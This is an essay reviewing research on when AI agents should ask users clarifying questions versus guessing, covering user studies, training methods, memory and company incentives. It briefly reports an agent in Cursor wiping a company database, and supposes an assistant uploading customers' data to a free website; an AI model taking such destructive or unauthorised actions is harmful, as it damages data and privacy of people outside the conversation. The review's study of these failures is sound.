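Users who pay by the token also pay for the code they discard. At these rates, an agent writes about 168 lines for every 100 that the user keeps. Baumann and colleagues found that when agents wrote virtually all the saved code, the median cost was $2.71 per 100 lines and the work took 10.7 minutes, compared with $0.92 and 5.5 minutes when people and agents both contributed. The difference in cost remained after adjusting for request type and project subject. But people may hand over different work when they leave all the code to an agent, so these figures don't show that contributing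 more code would have saved them money.

The computing is often cheap compared with the user's time. In *AM-Bench*, agents used 66,600 extra tokens when the context was unclear. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, those would cost 33 cents. That equals 40 seconds of a user's time at $30 an hour, and it might take the user longer than that to notice that the agent had used the wrong data. Under a flat subscription, the seller pays the 33 cents, but the user still has to find and correct the mistake.

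A wrong assumption can also harm people who didn't choose the agent or tell it what to do, such as the customers of a company that uses it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a program for writing code, wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), which appears to describe the same case, reports that the company's customers also temporarily lost data.

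A missing constraint is especially likely to harm people outside the conversation, because many constraints exist to protect them. If the shop's assistant uploads the customer list to a free website, the manager still gets a clean list on time, but the customers lose some privacy. The company that sells the assistant may not lose any business, because those customers aren't its subscribers.

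## How do people respond to being asked?

Most tests of how agents ask questions use simulated users, so they don't show whether real people find questions annoying. If questions make people give up, a company could reasonably avoid them even where a wrong assumption would cause serious problems. Researchers have studied real people's reactions in experiments with assistants and shopping systems, and in the records of a search engine that offered to clarify what users wanted.

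### Two questions before an answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant's help, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

Everyone made three decisions. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and an open preference. For example, one part of the smart lock decision required installation within a week but left open whether to install the lock oneself or pay somebody else. One of the three answers they received met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

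The mistakes never contradicted what people had told the assistant. Someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves got a plan for doing so, but it relied on a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. They could have caught this by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside it on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
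| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, and only 17% of them agreed that answering took extra effort. This weakens the claim that questions drive users away, at least when the questions are few and sensible.

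Some of the extra acceptance was justified. When the assistant had asked about a preference, its answer followed that preference. Otherwise it picked an option at random. People who had answered questions therefore had less reason to want changes. They asked for changes based on taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for people who had not answered questions.

But people who were asked questions also accepted more of the answers with planted mistakes, which the questions did nothing to remove. Most of the increase came from mistakes in parts of the decision that a question had covered. People accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part no question had covered and 39% when they got no questions at all.

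Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have answered a question about something, they treat it as settled. A paragraph that follows a person's own choice may also look right to them, whether or not they remember being asked. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every question led to a paragraph tailored to the reply.

The same thing could happen with the shop's customer list. The assistant asks whether lapsed customers should stay on it, and the manager says yes. The manager then checks that the finished list includes them and sends the mailing, without noticing that some had asked the shop to stop writing.

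The earlier calculation left out this drawback of asking. Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance of making some other mistake, which wastes 60 minutes if the manager misses it. If answering a question makes the manager 13 percentage points more likely to miss it, as in the experiment, the manager loses an extra 0.1 × 0.13 × 60 ≈ 0.8 minutes on average. In the original shop example, asking is still well worth it because it prevents 10.8 minutes of repairs. But a question that takes a minute to answer and saves only a minute and a half would no longer be worthwhile.

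The result also complicates the argument about commercial pressure. A company that judged its assistant by users' satisfaction, or by how often they accept an answer unchanged, would conclude from these figures that the assistant should ask more questions, and would miss that more of the accepted answers were faulty. Asking users about their trust in the assistant or their habits wouldn't reveal the problem either. Trust was about the same in both groups, and 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

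The results may not apply directly to ordinary users. Participants received £3 for finishing, so those who would normally have closed the window had a reason to stay. The questions were also probably better than those most assistants would ask. Zheng and colleagues generated three candidates for each part of a decision, and two researchers rated them to find the best. Every question offered two options with a benefit and a drawback for each, and nobody had to answer more than two questions per decision.

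The participants also weren't going to live in the apartment or fit the lock. People who had to live with the result might check more carefully, whether or not they were asked questions. The experiment covered only broken requirements that people could find by reading. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a mistake of that kind, but only one spotted a factual error.

### When people can ignore the question

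Research on search engines provides evidence about people who are free to skip a question, though most of it predates today's assistants. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a question and up to five possible answers in a box above its search results. Users could click an answer or go straight to the results.

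*MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) presents data on 414,362 different searches, each with a box of options for refining it. Bing had shown every box at least ten times, but only 17% received any clicks. The researchers chose the searches for variety and warn that the sample doesn't represent Bing's overall click rates. About 95% of the boxes contained no real question, only the instruction "select one to refine your search".

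In the study of 74.6 million displays, specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" got far more clicks than general ones that would fit almost any search. The gap between two common types was as large as 500%. Bing showed the questions with different searches, though, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Users were also about twice as likely to click when their search had one meaning but several aspects as when it had several meanings, even though a search with several meanings appears to need a question more. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning is usually much more common than the others and that Bing's top results already cover it. If so, people skip a question when a good guess is already on the page, which supports guessing when most people want the same thing.

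Sometimes the question showed people that they had left something out. When Bing asked which version of Windows people were looking for, Windows 10 got more than ten times as many clicks as any other version. Zamani and colleagues think these users had taken Windows 10 for granted and realised only afterwards that their search was ambiguous. A developer who saw those clicks might decide to assume Windows 10, which would be right for most people but not for those looking for another version.

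Users who clicked the boxes seemed a little happier with their searches. Signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a result quickly or rewording the search within a few minutes, were 16.6% less common in those sessions than on Bing as a whole. But users chose whether to click, and Bing didn't show a box for every search, so the clicks may not have caused the difference.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which they had 89 people search the web for information on set topics. Some saw no clarifying questions, while others saw questions that the researchers had written to be good, middling or poor, and could ignore them. For someone interested in the city of Bellevue in Washington, a good question asked which Bellevue they meant, and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

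On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.33 with no questions, 3.00 with only poor questions and 3.65 with only good ones. When every search brought up a question of some kind, satisfaction was between 3.17 and 3.32. The differences are small compared with how much individual ratings varied, so some may be due to chance.

The effect on efficiency was clearer. People found 1.7 relevant pages a minute without questions and 2.0 with only good questions, but no more than 1.4 when a question always appeared. Surprisingly, people who saw only poor questions found 1.9. They clicked on only 28% of those questions, so being able to ignore a bad question may have prevented most of its harm. Users can't ignore a question from an assistant that stops work until they reply.

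A good question could also revive some of people's interest after a poor one, but the poor question still seemed to lower their satisfaction. Satisfaction was 2.97 in sessions with two poor questions, 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one, and 3.33 with two good questions.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a separate laboratory study, also found that good questions improved people's satisfaction and their success at finding information. Middling questions did harm, as poor ones did, and people might be better off with no questions than with either kind. The results for middling questions differed in the study of 89 searchers, where people who saw only those questions gave an average rating of 3.63.

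So users have good reason to dislike many of the questions that assistants ask today, including those in *PersonaCUABench* about things the user had already mentioned. A company that removed those questions in response to complaints would improve its product. But if it discouraged questions in general, it would also lose the ones that people find useful.

### Answering questions or explaining everything

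When an assistant asks fewer questions, users who want a good result have to explain more at the start. So it may be fairer to compare the effort of answering questions with the effort of writing a complete request than with no effort.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) made this comparison. Each person had five minutes to convey their preferences to a language model. Some wrote a description, some labelled examples, and some answered questions the model generated as it went along. The person and the model then judged the same new cases separately, and the researchers measured how closely their judgments agreed.

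In three separate tasks, the model had to predict which of 16 articles a person would like, when they would consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what they would accept as a valid email address. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written descriptions did in the article and email tasks, and to about equally good ones in the bread task.

People also reported that answering questions took less effort than writing a description or labelling examples, and that it raised points they hadn't thought of. In an example from the paper, a person describing their reading tastes says they like science and outer space and dislike finance. They mention that they play tennis and read a lot about it only when the model asks about hobbies.

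In the earlier version, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), the questioning methods beat written descriptions in only six of ten comparisons. The 388 participants were paid by the hour, according to VentureBeat's *How can AI better understand humans?*, so they had no reason to hurry.

The equal time limit makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the experiment unlike most uses of an assistant. The shop's manager spent a few seconds, rather than five minutes, on the request to clean up the list. For someone like the manager, a question adds effort at first and saves effort only if they would otherwise have had to correct the result.

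In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) tested people who were freer to leave. They came through social media adverts and asked for a short document of their choice, such as a letter to the parents of a school robotics club or a divorce letter for a cat. The system asked three questions, then wrote one version that used the answers and one that didn't.

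People abandoned 14 of their 89 requests before the end. Nobody in the study got a document without questions, so we can't tell how many would have left anyway. In the invented example of a company deciding whether to ask, a 3% dropout rate was enough to make a question unprofitable. If the questions caused a quarter of the dropouts here, the dropout rate due to questions would be about 4%, though for three questions rather than one.

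Of the 71 responses that Tix could use, 41 favoured the document based on the answers, 25 favoured the other one, and 5 had no preference. After some people had revised their documents with further instructions, the split was 18 to 13 with 5 undecided, a difference that could be due to chance. Correcting a draft may therefore have some of the same benefit as answering questions, although several people found the revisions frustrating and couldn't get the document they had in mind.

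In a closing survey, 59% disagreed that the questions were annoying, and 74% said that answering made them think about their request in new ways. The survey missed those who had already left, who were probably the most annoyed. In an earlier pilot, people saw little value in questions about details they could easily fill in themselves, such as their own name or their organisation's. Such questions are easy for a developer to write but reveal almost nothing about what the user wants.

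### How many questions, and when

Paid participants will answer many questions when each one is quick. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a system that helped people find a product by asking them questions. Participants answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), people answered an average of 15 questions per product and typically spent five seconds on each question.

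These numbers probably overstate ordinary users' patience. In another product-search study, *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 paid workers answered an average of nine questions per product but said afterwards they were willing to answer only six. The questions also had an obvious purpose, since everyone knew the system was narrowing down a list. The manager who asks for a tidy customer list doesn't expect a search, and may not see why any question is necessary.

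More questions also bring more wrong answers. In the 2020 study of product questions, 12% to 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. The workers in *Learning to Ask* were wrong 12% of the time and unsure another 11%. The people in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* did better, answering 95% of questions correctly. An assistant that treats every reply as certain can introduce mistakes by asking.

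Shoppers' reactions to slow pages suggest that people are more patient at the start, and the search experiments give some support to this idea. In the study of 89 searchers, people were more likely to respond to a poor question if it was the first one they saw. They may have been more willing to help early on, or they may not yet have learned that the questions were poor.

In all these experiments, dealing with the assistant was the participant's only job. People often give an agent a task so that they can do something else. If the agent then asks a question, they lose the time it takes to answer plus the time it takes to get back to what they were doing. Horvitz designed LookOut to take this into account.

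In the original shop example, asking prevents so much repair work that it is worthwhile even if the manager then needs several minutes to get back to other work. If the manager can easily correct most wrong guesses, though, asking saves a net of only about 0.4 minutes, so losing another half-minute to the interruption makes guessing better. A busy manager might also click whichever option gets rid of the question, as people do with permission prompts, and the assistant would treat that click as a real preference.

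People should accept more interruption when more is at stake, but none of these experiments varied the stakes. The closest evidence is that 84% of the people in Tix's survey said they would answer questions if doing so led to better results. But when a question arrives, people have to guess whether answering it will improve the result, and so do raters who compare single replies.

The assistant may know something about the stakes that the user doesn't. The manager knows that Monday's mailing matters, but not that "clean up" could mean removing 900 people from it. The question "Should I remove inactive customers?" sounds like a technicality. "900 customers haven't bought anything for two years. Should they still get Monday's mailing?" takes a few seconds longer to read but gives the manager a reason to stop and answer.

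## Can an assistant learn what a user wants with fewer interruptions?

If people dislike pointless questions but benefit from good ones, an assistant could ask fewer, better questions. It could also look for the answer itself, show the user a draft, or keep working while it waits for a reply. All of these reduce friction, but some make the assistant more likely to misjudge what the user wants.

### Choosing better questions

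Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained the small model in *Asking What Matters* that matched GPT-5 with three questions per problem instead of five. They scored each set of questions it produced on four things and averaged the results:

- how many of the questions the request hadn't already answered
- how much the questions differed from each other and from questions about other problems
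- how many the user could answer
- how much the answers would probably help

A larger model, Qwen3 32B, judged whether a user could answer a question by looking for the answer in the full problem report. "Which Python version?" would usually pass this test, but not "What is the middleware execution order?", because people who report a bug rarely know such things.

To estimate how much an answer would help, the researchers gave an agent 700 reports with different kinds of information missing and compared its success. Details of the error seemed to help most, so they gave a question about the error over three times as much credit as one about what the program should do instead. The estimates were too imprecise to make this ranking certain.

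On 250 problems, the agent solved 22.4% without questions, 36.8% with the trained model's questions and 41.6% with the full reports. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, the agent solved only 24.4%. Only 37% of the fully trained model's questions were about missing information that the user could supply.

The score rewards whatever helps an agent pass a program's tests, and that doesn't always reveal what the user wants. Of the six kinds of information, the program's expected behaviour is closest to what the user wants. It was the subject of 21.5% of GPT-5's questions but only 16.7% of the trained model's. The lower share may be sensible for fixing bugs, where the aim is often obvious. A general assistant with the same training might complete more tasks while learning less about people's goals.

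Deng and colleagues' reward for questions that make the user's true goal seem more likely depends on a written version of that goal. During training, the model estimates the probability of that text before and after each question and answer:

reward = [log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation)] / L

Dividing by L, the number of tokens in the goal, keeps long goals from counting for more than short ones. If an answer raises the typical probability of each token from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is log 0.6 − log 0.5, or about 0.18. If the answer lowers that probability, the reward is negative. Staying silent earns zero, so the model can learn to stay silent rather than ask a useless question.

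The simulated user revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the model could not earn rewards by asking the user to tell it everything.

Deng and colleagues trained a small model to help an agent by asking questions. Training reduced its questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the agent's success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. When they instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, the agent succeeded in only 13.2% of tasks, compared with 15.4% with no questions. The test had only 165 tasks, so these differences may partly be due to chance, but they suggest that questions judged to be good don't always help the agent.

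This method needs somebody to write down the goal before training starts. It can't reward a question for helping a manager realise that lapsed customers matter, because the manager's goal didn't yet include them.

### Checking for gaps separately

An agent fixing a program may not check whether it has understood the request. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave that job to a second agent, which watches the first agent's progress and looks for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.40% of programming problems with missing details, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

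*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the research, reports that agents solved 54.80% of the problems when they asked no questions and 70.40% when they had the full descriptions. The two-agent system therefore recovered nearly all the success lost to missing details. It asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, mostly in the early and middle stages of the work. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, when answers tend to be less useful.

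A separate agent doesn't guarantee fewer questions. When the system used Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude, it also solved 69.40% of the problems, but it averaged 8.71 questions on each problem it asked about, up from 3.06.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has one agent give two ratings at every step: how confident it is in its next action, and how incomplete the request seems. A single confidence rating can't distinguish the two. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because many shirts look suitable or because the user didn't mention a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. The agent rates incompleteness from 0 to 1 before it acts, and must ask the user if the rating is at least 0.5.

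Five models used this method on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. On the household tasks, the method scored 73% higher than a single confidence rating on a measure that combined asking about vague requests with leaving clear ones alone. Results varied greatly between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the vague requests and GPT-5.1 on only 11%.

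Across all the tests, average success fell from 28.6% with a single rating to 27.0% with two. Matsnev found that in some of the failures, the agent had spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. Edwards and Schuster's design has another agent decide whether the request is complete, but it needs more computing.

In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues also separate doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model's predictions, but they look for gaps in the information a tool requires. An agent that looked only for such gaps could miss the number of guests in OpenAI's restaurant example.

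An agent may also recognise that it is making an assumption and still not ask about it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents on written briefs for engineering designs. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings, but the agent also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting it to questions about details it had marked as assumed stopped the needless questions but lost three correct results, because the agent didn't ask about some of the details it had marked.

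*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests each possible question before asking it. The method writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume another, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different results. This is close to the rule that a question has no value if the answer can't change the decision. In the shop, the assistant could clean the list both ways and find that the two versions differed by 900 customers.

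They compared methods on 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming tasks, with a limit of five questions per task. These are averages for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Method | Share of the necessary questions it asked | Share of its questions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| Edwards and Schuster | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| Fang and colleagues | 38.0% | 45.4% |

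Edwards and Schuster's design may have done worse here because agents had to ask their questions before writing the final program, which left the second agent little work to watch. Even the best method missed most of the necessary questions. It also has to write six programs to test one question, and it can detect that the results differ but not whether the user would care.

### Finding the answer without asking

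An assistant that finds the answer in the user's files saves an interruption, but it needs to know when to stop looking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate how likely the next search is to succeed after *k* searches have failed:

r × s × (1 − s)^k / [1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k]

Here *r* is the chance that the records contain the answer, and *s* is the chance that one search finds it if they do. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shop's files explain Monday's mailing, and a search would find the explanation half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the files don't contain the answer, so the chance falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third. Eventually, asking the manager becomes the better choice.

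The formula assumes that the agent recognises the right answer when it finds it. *Take It From Here* (2026), a test in which agents take over existing software projects, suggests this is optimistic. GPT-6 Astra found 68% of the relevant requirements in the projects' histories, but only 26% of the requirements it selected were relevant. An agent that followed every requirement it selected would impose many conditions that didn't apply to the task.

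Memory of past conversations has a similar problem. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such memory could spare people repeated questions and confirmations. They simulated four users, based on anonymised television characters, over 99 sessions set across four months. Some of the users' preferences differed between work and home, and some changed after the assistant did something unwelcome.

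Systems that retrieved relevant memories did no better at choosing how to help than an assistant with no memory. Storing notes on preferences in files helped, but the assistant also applied those preferences where they didn't belong. Even when the right preference was available, getting the assistant to change its usual behavior was hard.

An assistant can also keep relying on preferences the user has dropped. In *HabitusMem* (2026), the memory system correctly recorded that users had withdrawn a preference, but when two agents were asked ten questions about these preferences, one answered only one correctly and the other only two. A preference may also remain valid but not apply to the current task, as when a manager who normally removes lapsed customers wants to keep them for a win-back offer.

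An assistant's memories of a user can even affect its answers to factual questions. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added users' mistaken beliefs to such questions, presented as an assistant's memories. One model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

When an assistant knows little about a user, it may draw on other people's preferences. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that share memories across users. In one version, the agent is instructed to treat other people's preferences only as weak hints and to follow the current user's wherever the two conflict. But if the agent has nothing on record for the current user, it may act on those hints alone, and people with unusual needs would be asked less often and misunderstood more.

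The assistant can reduce this risk by stating which memory it used. If it writes "I kept the lapsed customers because you did last October," the manager can read that in a moment and object before the mailing goes out.

### Drafts, plans and alternatives

A question helps little if the user doesn't know what choices are available. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year's data the user wanted. All four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent could have checked the website first, then asked whether the 2024 data was acceptable.

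When agents asked about a requirement that users had left out of a request for information, the result met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request included the same requirements.

A plan lets the user correct the agent before it has done much work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope first and show what each action will change. It hypothesizes that such previews would lead to closer review and better decisions, but leaves this for other researchers to test.

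A plan may leave out the details that most need checking. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work with lists of what they should have settled before writing code. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make changes, 64.5% of those about how to make them, and 41.6% of those about constraints and testing. Codex showed the same pattern. If written plans have similar gaps, a user could approve one that omits a constraint the agent then breaks.

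Showing two finished versions may help people who can't picture the result from a plan. A manager who sees that one list has 900 more names than the other can choose between them without having thought about lapsed customers beforehand. The second list might cost a few cents in computing. A second version of a large program might cost $1, so for a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, it is worthwhile only if it saves more than two minutes.

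But two versions show only the choice the assistant thought of. If both lists include people who have asked the shop to stop writing, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Choosing a version might even make the manager less careful, since people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked answers less closely after answering questions.

### Asking while the work continues

An agent with an asynchronous question tool like the one OpenAI describes can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply. Wang and colleagues show that this can make it sensible to ask sooner and more often.

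In one example from Wang and colleagues, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, a single search shows whether they do, and the user is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and the user has to answer in 50% of cases. If the agent has one more piece of work to do, it should ask immediately and search only if the user is away. The user then has to answer in 75% of cases, but this is still the best policy once delays, searches and interruptions are all counted. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents shouldn't be judged "solely by how rarely they ask questions".

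An agent can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer before the user replies. This makes asking early less wasteful, though the user may already have seen the notification.

When one person supervises several agents, the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delayed each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three simpler rules. But the model assumes that people's answers are always correct and the agent already has good estimates of the probabilities.

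An agent can even start on work that depends on the answer if that work is easy to undo. While it waits, the shop's assistant could save a list without the lapsed customers as a new file and delete it later if necessary, but it shouldn't send the mailing before the user answers.

### What a company would choose

Companies have good reason to train models to ask better questions. Users get fewer interruptions and better results, and small models can choose the questions with little compute once they are trained. A company that measured only task completion might still neglect questions about constraints, because agents often complete tasks without the answers.

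Memory is probably even more attractive to a company. It makes the assistant feel quicker and more personal, and users may hesitate to switch to a competitor that has no information about them. The company can get these benefits even if some remembered preferences are wrong, so it could rely on memory more than is good for its users. Asking questions while work continues also suits companies, since the agent keeps making progress and the user doesn't have to answer right away.

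A second agent that looks for gaps is harder to justify on cost alone. Edwards and Schuster's design solved 8.2 more problems per hundred than a single agent. Suppose each failure leads to one more attempt, which costs a flat-fee seller $1 in computing. The second agent then saves the seller about 8 cents per problem. If each failure also wastes 30 minutes of a user's time, worth $15, users save an average of $1.23 per problem. A second agent that cost 20 cents per problem would be worth the money to users but would lose the seller money, unless enough people stayed or paid more because of the better results.

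The same is true of drafting two versions or testing questions by writing several programs. A seller that charges by the token can pass on the cost, but its customers must believe the extra work is worth paying for. These designs seem more likely to appear in professional products, where mistakes are expensive and buyers compare results, than in a free assistant.

### Measuring whether users got what they wanted

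To tell whether any of these designs has improved elicitation, a company could start by counting corrections, since counts of completed tasks or questions won't show it. It could separate corrections that report a fault from those that supply something missing from the original request. "You deleted the wrong column" reports a fault, while "Keep the lapsed customers, this is a win-back offer" supplies something the assistant failed to find out. The company would also have to count users who give up, or an assistant could appear to improve by discouraging people from replying.

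The company could find some mistakes that users never mention by recording how often people undo a change, restore an older file or redo the work themselves within a week. It would need permission to keep observing users' files, and it would still miss harm that doesn't show in the result, such as uploading customers' addresses to an unsuitable website.

Satisfaction ratings would be more useful if they were collected after the person has used the result. A week after the mailing, the company could ask the manager, "Did the list include the people you wanted to reach?" This is better than asking whether the assistant was helpful, because it makes the manager check something specific. If 1,000 randomly chosen users replied and 20% said no, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, as long as those who replied were typical of all users.

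A company could also test its assistant's guesses. In one of every hundred tasks where the assistant would normally guess, it could record its guess, then ask the user and compare the answer with the guess. If the two differed in 20 of 100 such cases, the company would know that roughly a fifth of these guesses were wrong, and could work out which were worth replacing with questions. A few users would get an extra question, but the company would learn about mistakes that don't appear in its other records.

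This test covers only the gaps that the assistant notices. To find the others, the company could wait until some users have used the result, then pay them to explain everything they had wanted from it. Reviewers would compare each explanation with what the assistant did. This would be slow and fairly expensive, and the users might have changed their minds by then.
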